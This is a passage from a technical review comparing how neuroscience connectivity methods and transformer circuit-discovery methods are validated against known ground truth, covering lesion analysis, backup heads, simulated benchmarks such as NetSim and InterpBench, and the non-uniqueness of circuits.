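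Fakhar and Hilgetag present combined lesions as a response to the problems in the microprocessor study, but they acknowledge that Shapley values do not show what a component computes. On the chip, MSA could divide the credit for running Donkey Kong more fairly, but it would not identify any transistor as part of an adder.

Shapley values can also make redundant components look unimportant when there are many of them. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra's string section. The other players can usually cover for a missing one, so each has a small value, although losing the whole section would badly damage the performance. A circuit that keeps only components with high individual values might leave out all the components in such a group.

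The biggest practical obstacle to testing combinations of lesions is the amount of computation. A network of 19 neurons has 524,288 possible combinations, and the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Fakhar and Hilgetag reduced the work by sampling 1,000 orders in which to lesion the neurons. For GPT-2 small, the same method would still require testing about 144,000 altered versions of the model for its heads, or about 32 million for its edges, each on a full set of prompts.

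Researchers have nevertheless extended MSA to larger systems. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants that need less computation and tested them on networks with up to 100 elements. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied MSA to the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They kept the number of units manageable by analysing its 256 "experts", large blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens.

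### Backup heads in transformers

The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small contains redundancy of this kind. Three name-mover heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper from July 2026, reports that removing all three reduces the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads compensate for much of the loss, as their direct contribution to the lead rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

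This is an example of self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one. A brain can reorganise itself after an injury, but the transformer's weights do not change. Its existing weights already make the backup heads respond differently, in the same forward pass, when the name movers' output is missing.

Self-repair can also happen without backup heads. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing one head's output can amplify what remains. Some heads suppress a name that has already been copied to the stream, and they may have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

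Self-repair makes single ablations underestimate both the name movers, whose loss is partly hidden, and the backups, which do little until they are needed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups are impossible to detect in the intact model. A simplified version of the proof uses the output

*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

where *q* is 1 when the main component works and 0 when it doesn't, and *b* is 1 when the backup is present. While *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*. Removing the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. An irrelevant component could have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. But once *q* is 0, the output equals *b*, and removing the backup reduces it from 1 to 0.

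The paper's method therefore tests each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components:

score = effect of removing the head after the main set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Each effect is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. Suppose removing a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 1.2 after the name movers are removed. Its score is the difference, 1.1, which suggests it is a backup. A head with an effect of 2 in both cases scores zero, even if it is important.

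If the main set is a single component, the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the interaction term in the earlier example. With three name movers, the change also includes interactions that involve several of them at once. The method measures all these interactions together, without testing every combination.

The paper tested how well several methods ranked the eight known backups above GPT-2 small's other heads, excluding the name movers:

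| Method | When it measures importance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Intact model | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, an improved form of attribution patching | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect alone | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, taking the difference | 0.941 |

EAP-IG was close to chance here, although it would have found both components in min(1, *a* + *b*). A likely reason is that it interpolates between two prompts and the name movers work on both, so its path may never reach a state in which the backups have to take over.

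Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, so even an AUROC of 0.941 leaves errors near the top of the ranking. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557. Testing against the known backups also slightly favours this ranking, because researchers originally identified them in a similar way, by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose contribution grew. A score closer to that original procedure reached an AUROC of 0.971.

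Two further experiments support this result. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The second experiment removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their original outputs, which prevented them from compensating. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead, although the result for random heads varied widely.

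Conditional co-ablation takes much less compute than MSA. It needs two tests for each candidate and two shared by all candidates, or 284 in total for GPT-2 small. On a single GPU this took about six seconds, and a model with 8 billion parameters took about six minutes.

The main limitation is that the researcher has to know which components to remove first. If single ablations missed the main components because of self-repair, the researcher has no obvious place to start.

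The evidence outside this circuit is also weaker. In 11 of 12 other tests, the scores agreed with a direct measure of how much each head compensated, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for copying repeated text helped more than adding random heads. Compared with other heads known to do the same job, the selected heads helped more in only five of the eight.

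### A search that found no backup circuit

Some circuits have no obvious backup. Punzo and colleagues removed their animacy circuits from the computation graph and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The original circuits had faithfulness between 0.86 and 0.92, while the best replacements scored less than 0.001 in all four models.

They also tried removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections, which reduced the full model's faithfulness to below 0.1. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections never reduced it below 0.58. A new search of the remaining graph again found nothing useful, with a maximum faithfulness of 0.056.

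This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that could do the task by itself. Punzo and colleagues note that it does not rule out a backup spread over many more edges, or one that a different measure or dataset would reveal.

The result is also compatible with the backups in the indirect object circuit, because the two studies removed different kinds of parts. The name movers act near the end of their circuit, so removing them leaves the information they use available to other heads. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. Without it, even later components that could act as backups may not receive the information they need about the verb. A closer comparison would leave the early connections intact and remove only the later MLP blocks, which contribute most directly to the choice between a person and an inanimate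 cause.

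## Ground truth that does not resemble the real system

A known network is a good test of a method only if it resembles the real one in the ways that affect that method. NetSim and the transformers with planted circuits both greatly simplify the real systems. Some simplifications make the task easier and others make it harder, often depending on the method.

### NetSim's simplifications

Five settings that most NetSim simulations share have drawn criticism. The table shows which methods each one probably helps or hurts:

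| Setting | Probably helps | Probably hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Neural noise about 5 per cent as strong as the signal | Patel's tau and pairwise likelihood ratios, which can fail when regions are noisy | No method in particular |
| Few connections and almost no feedback loops | Bayes nets and LiNGAM, which assume that there are no loops | Methods that can detect feedback |
| The same 50-millisecond delay throughout the network | Methods that assume one delay for all connections | Methods that allow for several delays |
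| One measurement every 3 seconds | Methods that ignore timing | Granger causality and transfer entropy |
| 200 time points per region | Correlation, which needs little data | LiNGAM and other methods that use the shape of a signal's distribution |

Some of these settings are realistic. Bielczyk and colleagues describe typical scans as having less than one measurement per second and a few hundred time points, which is close to NetSim. The low noise and lack of feedback are harder to justify. Even when a person performs a task, the BOLD signal changes by only 2 to 3 per cent of its average, so noise can easily obscure it. Two-way connections are found throughout networks of neurons.

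Testing on simulated networks without feedback loops hides a weakness of Patel's tau that causes errors only when two nodes influence each other. Suppose X drives Y with a strength of 0.5 and Y drives X with a strength of 0.3. Patel's tau detects only the stronger influence and draws one arrow, from X to Y. Pairwise likelihood ratios and the classifier that Bielczyk and colleagues built have the same limitation.

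The fixed delay probably matters less for fMRI. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues note that researchers generally consider delays unnecessary in models of fMRI data, but that delays can profoundly affect electrical recordings. For example, if two regions oscillate ten times a second and one excites the other with a 50-millisecond delay, the excitation arrives half a cycle late. The second region's activity then peaks when the first region's is lowest, so the connection looks inhibitory. The BOLD signal is too slow to show this effect.

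### Whether the simulation contains what a method looks for

Smith, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI*, raised a more basic objection to NetSim. (The first author is Jason Smith, not the Stephen Smith who led the NetSim study.) NetSim's ground truth specifies the location and strength of each connection, but different methods are designed to detect different kinds of connection. A method will fail if the simulation doesn't contain the kind it is designed to detect.

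Correlation and LiNGAM treat each time point as a separate sample, so shuffling the time points in the same way for every region would not change their results. Granger causality, however, depends entirely on the order of the time points. NetSim scored all three methods against the same wiring matrix.

NetSim's data contain almost none of the influence that Granger causality is used to detect. The direct effect of a brief change in neural activity shrinks by a factor of *e* every 50 milliseconds, so by the next measurement, usually 3 seconds later, it has shrunk by a factor of *e*⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶.

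This explains Granger causality's poor score but doesn't make the score unfair. Neurons in a real brain also influence one another within milliseconds, and someone who applies Granger causality to a slow scan usually wants to find those influences. The objection would be stronger if regions of a real brain also had slow interactions that NetSim left out.

Jason Smith and colleagues responded by deriving one equation that covers three methods: a version of DCM with random fluctuations, the autoregressive model behind Granger causality, and a switching model that lets connections change between task conditions. They simulated data from this equation and ran all three methods on the data. Each did better than chance, and the switching model was the most accurate in every comparison.

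This comparison is fairer to the three methods, but it has the same weakness as testing DCM on data from a DCM. All three methods start with equations that suit the data, so the results don't show how well they would work on a brain that follows different equations. If researchers only used data that suits the methods, the tests would never reveal a method's wrong assumptions about the brain.

Benchmarks for language models can have the same mismatch. For example, *Pando* tested attribution graphs on decision rules planted in the attention weights, even though these graphs freeze attention.

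### Tests on living networks

A few researchers have tested connectivity methods on animals or people for whom they had independent evidence about the wiring. Olivier David and colleagues studied rats with an inherited form of epilepsy. Electrodes in the rats' brains showed that the seizures started in an area of the cortex that processes touch and spread from there. In 2008 they reported that Granger causality and DCM could both find the direction of spread from fMRI, but only at the group level and after removing the effects of the blood response.

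In a later study, Patel's tau did no better than chance on the rat data. NetSim had given the opposite result, with Patel's tau the best method for finding the direction of connections and Granger causality doing poorly. One likely reason is that NetSim's blood responses varied between regions and Granger causality worked directly on the BOLD signals. Removing the blood response gave Granger causality a signal closer to the neural activity.

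Removing the blood response can itself introduce errors. One approach is to estimate neural activity from the BOLD signal, then look for connections in the estimate. Valdes-Sosa and colleagues consider this suboptimal because the second step treats the estimated activity as certain. They prefer to fit the blood response and the connections together, as DCM does.

The rat result shows that NetSim's ranking can fail on real data. It does not prove that Granger causality is generally better than Patel's tau, because the network had only three regions and a seizure produces a much stronger and more synchronised signal than a resting brain does.

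A 2013 test on people agreed better with NetSim. Dawson and colleagues ran many of the same methods on resting scans of the human visual cortex. They divided each of three visual areas into regions that respond to the centre, middle and edge of the visual field, which gave nine nodes. They used the anatomy of monkeys, whose visual areas researchers have mapped in detail, as the ground truth.

With more than an hour of scanning, plain correlation found 85 per cent of the expected connections, regularised inverse covariance 84 per cent and partial correlation 81 per cent. With 8.5 minutes, correlation was still the best method but found only 65 per cent. As in NetSim, these methods detected connections well given enough data. The small differences between them are less informative, because human and monkey wiring may not match exactly.

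Researchers have also tested these methods on a cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs. Electrode experiments have established how these neurons connect, so the results can be checked against wiring from the same species. Methods based on linear models typically failed to recover the circuit from recordings of the neurons' electrical spikes. Gerhard and colleagues succeeded in 2013 with a model designed for spikes, as long as they chose a suitable threshold for accepting a connection. On an unknown circuit, they would have had no known connections to help them choose that threshold.

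### When simulated data give the answer away

A simulation can also contain clues that real data lack. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found one in popular benchmarks for causal discovery, the problem of inferring causes from data. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops.

In these benchmarks, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise of its own. If A causes B with weight *w*, then

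variance of B = *w*² × variance of A + variance of B's noise

If A causes B and B causes C, with both weights equal to 1.5 and a noise variance of 1 for each variable, then A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2.25 × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and C has a variance of 2.25 × 3.25 + 1 = 8.31. Sorting the variables in order of increasing variance gives the correct causal order without any causal reasoning.

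Reisach and colleagues built a simple method, *sortnregress*, to exploit this pattern. It sorts the variables by variance, then predicts each one from all those before it and drops the predictors it doesn't need. In the example, it predicts B from A, and C from A and B. Because A affects C only through B, A adds nothing once B is included, and the method keeps just the two correct arrows.

Benchmark designers commonly draw the size of each weight at random between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of the weights are then greater than 1, which is enough to make an effect more variable than its cause if the two have no other connection. Smaller weights often produce the same pattern because the effect also has its own noise. Reisach and colleagues measured what they call varsortability, the share of causal paths that lead from a less variable quantity to a more variable one. It averaged more than 0.94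 in their linear simulations, compared with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ordering.

This explains the surprisingly good results of two well-known algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. NOTEARS looks for the network with the smallest squared prediction error. Suppose A causes B with a weight of 1, and both noises have a variance of 1, so that A has a variance of 1 and B of 2. The table compares the two possible arrows:

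| Data | Error if A causes B | Error if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Both variables rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

In each sum, the first number is the variance of the supposed cause, which has no predictor, and the second is the variance left in the other variable after prediction. The correct arrow has the smaller error on the original scale, but the two errors are equal after rescaling.

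On the original data, *sortnregress* matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 made NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise much less accurate. The GOLEM version that allows unequal noise improved, but it also failed to recover the true network. Methods such as the PC algorithm should not have this problem, because their independence tests do not depend on the variables' scale.

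Variance is an unreliable guide to cause in real data because it depends on the units. If a researcher measures A in centimetres instead of metres, its variance rises 10,000-fold and A may move from first to last in the order. Even with matching units, a cause can vary more than its effect. In Reisach and colleagues' example, a darts player's distance from the board may vary much more than the distance by which the darts miss. In real protein-signalling data, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance, and the algorithms no longer showed the consistent pattern seen in simulation.

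Rescaling leaves some clues to causal direction. In a chain of four variables with all weights and noise variances equal to 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. After rescaling, the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. They rise along the causal direction because the noise added at each step is a smaller share of the total variance than at the step before. A simple rule that follows rising correlations can therefore find the direction of such chains more often than chance.

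The pattern also appears in simulations with non-linear relationships. For one set of sparse networks, Reisach and colleagues drew an arrow from every less variable quantity to every more variable one. This method scored 7.7 on a measure of how many intervention effects are wrongly predicted, compared with 27.9 for a random order. They recommend that benchmark designers report varsortability and include a simple sorting method for comparison.

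NetSim may contain the same clue, because a region that others drive receives their activity on top of its own input. That clue would not help correlation or partial correlation, which do not depend on the signals' scale. Variance sorting would also be pointless in a transformer, because the computation graph already fixes the order of the components. A planted circuit can instead reveal which components do anything at all.

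### What the zeros in a compiled model reveal

Tracr models contain no superposition, and Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero. An analyst could probably find most of a compiled circuit by listing the components that write anything to the residual stream and checking which later components read the dimensions they write to. The same approach would fail in GPT-2 small because almost every component has a non-zero connection to every later one.

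Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, warn that interpretability tools might exploit the tidiness of compiled models. They suggest treating tests on these models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Rotating the residual stream might help by spreading each variable over many dimensions. This would make the model harder to read without changing what it computes.

They also tried compressing the stream, which forces variables to share dimensions. For the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, they trained only a matrix that compresses the stream, leaving the program's own weights unchanged. The program worked essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14. In a version with eight, the two main variables mostly kept their own dimensions, the irrelevant input tokens disappeared, and the position variables overlapped, as superposition would predict.

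But compression made the correct answer less certain. A compressed program for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original program stored each number's target position by activating one of several dimensions, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the original program no longer exactly described the compressed model.

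Compiled models also lack some kinds of computation found in language models. Tracr's programs produce a definite answer, whereas the components of a language model often make some words slightly more likely and others less likely. For example, the negative name movers in the indirect object circuit lower the score of the correct name. Tests on a compiled model would not reveal that a method overlooks such components.

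### How natural are SIIT models?

SIIT was meant to keep the known circuit while making the weights more natural. Gupta and colleagues checked this by training ordinary transformers on the same tasks and comparing them with Tracr models, SIIT models and models trained without the strictness loss.

They first compared the distributions of the weights. This test used the model that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens. They then ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and recorded how accuracy changed. If two models are similar from ACDC's point of view, their accuracy should rise and fall at the same thresholds. The table shows how closely each type of model resembled an ordinary one:

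| Comparison with an ordinary transformer | Tracr | SIIT | Without strictness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between weight distributions (lower is closer) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between accuracy curves, average of five tasks (higher is closer) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

SIIT models were much closer to ordinary transformers than Tracr models were. Models trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer still, but components outside their circuits affected the output, so their ground truth was unreliable. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between training with and without this loss too small to support strong conclusions. If the differences are real, the strictness loss makes the ground truth more reliable but the model slightly less like an ordinary transformer.

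Neither test is a close check of how the model works. Two weight matrices can contain the same numbers in different arrangements, so they can have identical distributions but compute completely different things. The second test covers more of the model's behaviour, but it uses ACDC, one of the algorithms the benchmark is supposed to evaluate. It might miss a difference that affects a gradient-based method such as EAP but not ACDC.

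SIIT models are also unusually clean. In 11 of the 16 main models, patching any component of the planted circuit changed the answer almost every time. In GPT-2 small, patching a component of the published indirect object identification circuit changed the answer only 2.8 per cent of the time on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

In InterpBench's model of indirect object identification, patching the median component of the circuit changed the answer 99 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent in GPT-2 small on nearly the same task. Part of this gap arises because each part of the InterpBench circuit occupies a whole layer of four heads, while the GPT-2 figure is for single heads. The InterpBench circuit is still much easier to distinguish from its surroundings, because patching a component outside it changed the answer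 at most 0.1 per cent of the time.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the self-repair that makes single ablations misleading in GPT-2 small. The training of the newer models discourages backups, and Tan and colleagues note that the models based on Tracr programs have no normalisation layers, so they lack the rescaling that can partly make up for a missing head. A discovery algorithm that cannot find backups could therefore score very well on InterpBench.

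Each InterpBench model also performs only one algorithmic task. A language model has many circuits, and a single head may belong to several. Gupta and colleagues did not use their models to test sparse autoencoders, because models this small have too few features for a meaningful test. They suggest training several circuits into the same model.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark is useful despite these limitations, because a method that can't find circuits in such simple models will not find them in large ones. This is convincing only if the benchmark is easier than a language model in every respect. It may not be easier for EAP, which may have done badly because SIIT models have very small gradients. A language model is often unsure of the next word, so its gradients may be more informative.

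Lindner and colleagues similarly write that some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled models lack. Such a method could fail the "minimum bar" and still work on a language model. The best evidence against a method is therefore a failure that researchers can trace to a property language models also have. An error from EAP's straight-line assumption would be one example, because the metric also curves in GPT-2 small.

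### Methods trained on the benchmark's own generator

The resemblance between simulation and reality matters even more when a method learns from simulated data. Bielczyk and colleagues did this for fMRI, and Tan and colleagues did it for circuit discovery:

| | Bielczyk and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method learns from | 1,000 simulated pairs of regions | 25 transformers with planted circuits |
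| Tested on | NetSim | 16 other transformers with planted circuits |
| What training and test data share | DCM equations | Tracr programs and SIIT training |
| What differs | NetSim has larger networks, noise and slower sampling | The test programs and circuits do not match those used in training |

Bielczyk and colleagues extended the idea behind pairwise likelihood ratios, which find the driver from the difference between the averages of X²Y and XY². Their classifier uses many differences of this kind:

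*C*ₖₗ = average of (*X*ᵏ*Y*ˡ − *X*ˡ*Y*ᵏ)

The powers *k* and *l* range from 0 to 5 and can be fractions. With *k* = 2 and *l* = 1, the formula gives the original comparison. A fractional power of a negative number is a complex number; for example, the square root of −1 is *i*. The classifier therefore receives both a real and an imaginary part, and the imaginary part carries information about the moments when a signal is below its average.

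To find out which differences reveal direction, the researchers simulated 1,000 pairs of regions with a DCM, giving each region its own blood response and its own input. They set the connection strength to 0.9, left out neural noise, and took 200 measurements per second for ten minutes, far more than a scanner could. For each combination of powers, they recorded whether the difference was usually positive or negative when the first region drove the second. They also simulated unconnected pairs to select the combinations that best distinguished a real connection from none.

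On the NetSim data, the classifier identified the direction of connections at least as well as the other methods. It had been trained on noise-free pairs of regions, so NetSim tested whether it could cope with noise, slower sampling and larger networks. But this test could not show whether the classifier would work if the brain's blood response followed different equations, because NetSim, like the training data, was generated by a dynamic causal model (DCM). The experiments with unequal noise and signal strength have the same limitation.

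The classifier can use the shape of the signals but not the difference in their variances, because the method first rescales both signals to a variance of 1. With *k* = 2 and *l* = 0, the formula compares the two variances, so after rescaling the result is always zero. The abstract nevertheless gives drawing an arrow from a low-variance signal to a high-variance one as an example of how the classifier could work, which sounds like the variance sorting that Reisach and colleagues exposed.

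Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to score each edge in a transformer's computation graph. For each edry, the network receives the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, the gradient, and what the edge carries from one component to the next. It combines these with information from neighbouring edges to produce the score. The network is trained on models with known circuits and then applied to new models, whereas ACDC and EAP start from scratch on every model.

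To avoid testing the network on near-copies of its training data, they grouped models with matching programs, behaviour or circuits and kept each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This left only seven groups for training, containing 25 models. The test set included larger graphs, with up to 1,520 edges compared with 262 in training.

The network's median edge AUROC on the 16 test models was 0.946, and the middle half of its scores ranged from 0.841 to 0.980. Preventing edges from exchanging information lowered the median only to 0.926. Most of the network's success therefore came from each edge's own features, and information about neighbouring edges added a little.

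Training on similar models did not make the network better than the older algorithms. When each method could select no more edges than the true circuit contained, the median share of correct edges was 53 per cent for the network, 58 per cent for EAP-IG, 60 per cent for EAP and 71 per cent for ACDC. The network may have had too few distinct circuits to learn from, or the regularities in its training set may not have carried over to the test models.

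Producing more training data was difficult. Only eight of the 30 new candidate models passed the check for reproducing their program's behaviour. Seven went into the training set and one into the test set.

This filtering is necessary because a model that does not follow its program has no reliable ground truth. But it also limits the benchmark to programs that SIIT can train into a transformer. If these programs tend to have simpler circuits, scores on the benchmark will overstate how well a method would do on circuits that are harder to train in.

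Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits and suggest testing the network on larger, ordinary language models next. Weight-sparse transformers could provide an intermediate test because they develop their own circuits during training. But the reference circuits for these models come from researchers' analysis rather than a program, so if the network's result differs from the reference, either could be wrong.

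## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

A discovery method's circuit can differ from the reference without either being wrong, because a network can contain several circuits that pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence fits only one value of it. Likewise, a brain's wiring is identifiable if only one network could have produced the recordings, and a circuit is identifiable if only one subgraph meets the researcher's criteria.

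### Wiring that recordings cannot separate

Bayes net methods cannot tell a chain of brain regions, X → Y → Z, from the reverse chain, X ← Y ← Z, or the fork, X ← Y → Z, because all three imply the same conditional independences.

The three networks can also produce the same correlations. If every connection has a coefficient of 0.8 and every signal has a variance of 1, then in all three networks Y has a correlation of 0.8 with both X and Z, and X and Z have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. If the signals are also Gaussian and their timing carries no useful information, even an endless recording would not be enough to tell which network produced it.

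An intervention on Y would. Suppose an experimenter raises Y's activity by 1:

| Wiring | Change in X | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | 0.8 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.8 |

This experiment does not establish whether Y influences Z directly or through an unrecorded region. It also does not prove that X drives Y, even if the result matches the chain. If an unrecorded region H drives both X and Y, and Y drives Z, the correlations can be the same as in the chain, and raising Y would still change only Z. To rule this out, the experimenter has to intervene on X as well, which changes Y in the chain but not in the network with H.

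### Two circuits with nearly the same measured connection

Neuroscientists usually can't record every neuron in a circuit. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for the effect of these hidden neurons in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*. The measured influence of one neuron on another is approximately the direct influence plus a contribution from every path through hidden neurons. Each path's contribution is the product of its connection strengths and the gains of its hidden neurons, where gain is how strongly a neuron's firing responds to input.

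They used the formula to build two circuits with different wiring. In both, neuron 1 excites neuron 2 and a hidden neuron, 3, which inhibits neuron 2. In the three-neuron circuit, neuron 3 becomes less responsive after it fires. In the four-neuron circuit it does not, but neuron 1 also excites a second hidden neuron, 4, which inhibits neuron 3.

A simplified version shows how the two can match. Suppose every excitatory connection has a strength of 1, every inhibitory one a strength of −1, and every hidden neuron a gain of 0.5. Suppose also that neuron 3's reduced responsiveness halves its contribution in the three-neuron circuit.

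| Path from neuron 1 to neuron 2 | Three-neuron circuit | Four-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 |
| Through neuron 3 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Through neuron 4, then neuron 3 | No such path | 0.25 |
| Measured influence | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the original model, influences also unfold over time, and the measured responses of the two circuits were nearly identical throughout. Stimulating neuron 1 would not help distinguish the circuits, because neuron 2's response combines the influence of all the paths. Brinkman and colleagues note that very precise data might reveal the small differences, but collecting enough of it may be impractical. Recording the hidden neurons would be a more direct solution.

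Brinkman and colleagues also simulated networks of 1,000 neurons. When connection strengths shrank in proportion to the number of inputs each neuron received, hidden neurons made almost no difference. When strengths shrank only with the square root of that number, which fits experiments on cultured neural tissue better, the typical distortion reached about half the size of a true connection. This distortion depended on the fraction of neurons recorded, not the absolute number. With only three neurons recorded, connections appeared between pairs that had no direct link.

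Full access to a transformer lets researchers determine which components influence which, but not which subgraph is responsible for a behaviour, because several may meet the definition of a circuit.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

The most thorough demonstration comes from networks small enough to test every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

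They next tried to explain what each neuron in these circuits does by matching its activations to a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A neuron's activations often fitted more than one gate. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Interpretability researchers also work in the other direction, by choosing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has at least two natural algorithms:

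- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The test is to change an intermediate step of the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check that both give the same output. Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways of matching neurons to the steps of these two algorithms that passed every such test. These included matches for both algorithms, whose intermediate steps differ, so even this causal test could not show which one the network was using.

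Larger networks had more competing explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 when the search started from circuits and 8 when it started from algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation when the search started from circuits.

These counts probably include many near-duplicates, since a circuit that works will often still work with one harmless connection added. The tasks were also very simple for the networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four gates didn't reduce it significantly further. A language model has to use its components for far more tasks, which might reduce the number of valid circuits, but it also has vastly more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues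 still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

### Looking for a tiebreaker

In other experiments on small XOR networks, researchers tried to choose among the circuits that passed. Some had the same number of connections but different wiring, and often neither of two circuits contained the other. The researchers first compared only input-output behaviour, adding noise to the inputs and then using values far outside the training range, such as 10 instead of 1. The two leading circuits performed too similarly to separate. In a network trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and another on extreme ones.

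When the experimenters changed neurons shared by the circuit and the full network, keeping the values within their normal range, one of the two leading circuits predicted the full network's response slightly better. At more extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the neurons had reached their maximum output, so these tests didn't help distinguish between them. Changing neurons outside the circuits had little effect at normal values, as expected if the circuits are complete. At extreme values, it changed the full network's behaviour and every circuit failed. On average across all these tests, one of the leading circuits did better, but not by enough to rule out the other.

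Size is another possible tiebreaker, but the smallest circuit can be extremely hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, distinguish minimal circuits, which stop working if any part is removed, from minimum circuits, which have the fewest parts of any that work. Suppose a network can produce an answer through either of two separate routes, one with five neurons and one with three. Both are minimal, but only the three-neuron route is minimum. An algorithm that deletes neurons one at a time could break the three-neuron route first and finish with the five-neuron one, with no sign that a smaller circuit had existed.

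Adolfi and colleagues studied the search for a circuit below a given size that matches the whole network's output, either on one known input or on all possible inputs. They proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case in practical time as networks grow. The difficulty remains in shallow networks, and for many versions even approximate answers are intractable to find.

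These proofs concern the worst case and networks made only of MLP layers, so a particular trained transformer might be easier. But they show that no general-purpose algorithm can be expected to guarantee the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is tractable to pursue a more modest goal, a working circuit that contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. For example, one can delete neurons in any fixed order until the output changes, then restore the last one. The resulting circuit works and is known to fail without that neuron, although it may also contain many neurons it does not need.

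### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Researchers can look for different circuits that do the same job in a language model, even though they can't check every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with their copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, then has to produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each of five sets of prompts in five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits. Four of the sets each used words from a single frequency band, and the fifth used a natural mixture.

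In the largest model, two circuits for different word-frequency bands shared on average 37 per cent of the edges that appeared in either. Two circuits from repeated runs on the same band shared 39 per cent, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the edges common to all five sets of prompts and added the edges found for only one set. Across the five models, the average improvement on the other sets was 81 to 97 per cent as large as on the set where ACDC had found those added edges. In every model except the smallest, the edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

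They also tested the full models, without using the circuits, by taking a model's internal state at the end of one prompt and inserting it into the run on another. In all but the smallest model, this produced the first prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

Such results would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorised pair of tokens. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21 per cent of their edges, compared with 79 per cent for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific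 to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least ones as distinct as these.

### Two circuits that share 4 per cent of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), unlike Bayat Makou and colleagues, tried to make their circuits different from one another in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They used DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that looks for circuits that still work when everything outside them is set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for each edge it reused.

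For indirect object identification in GPT-2, this produced two circuits that always gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

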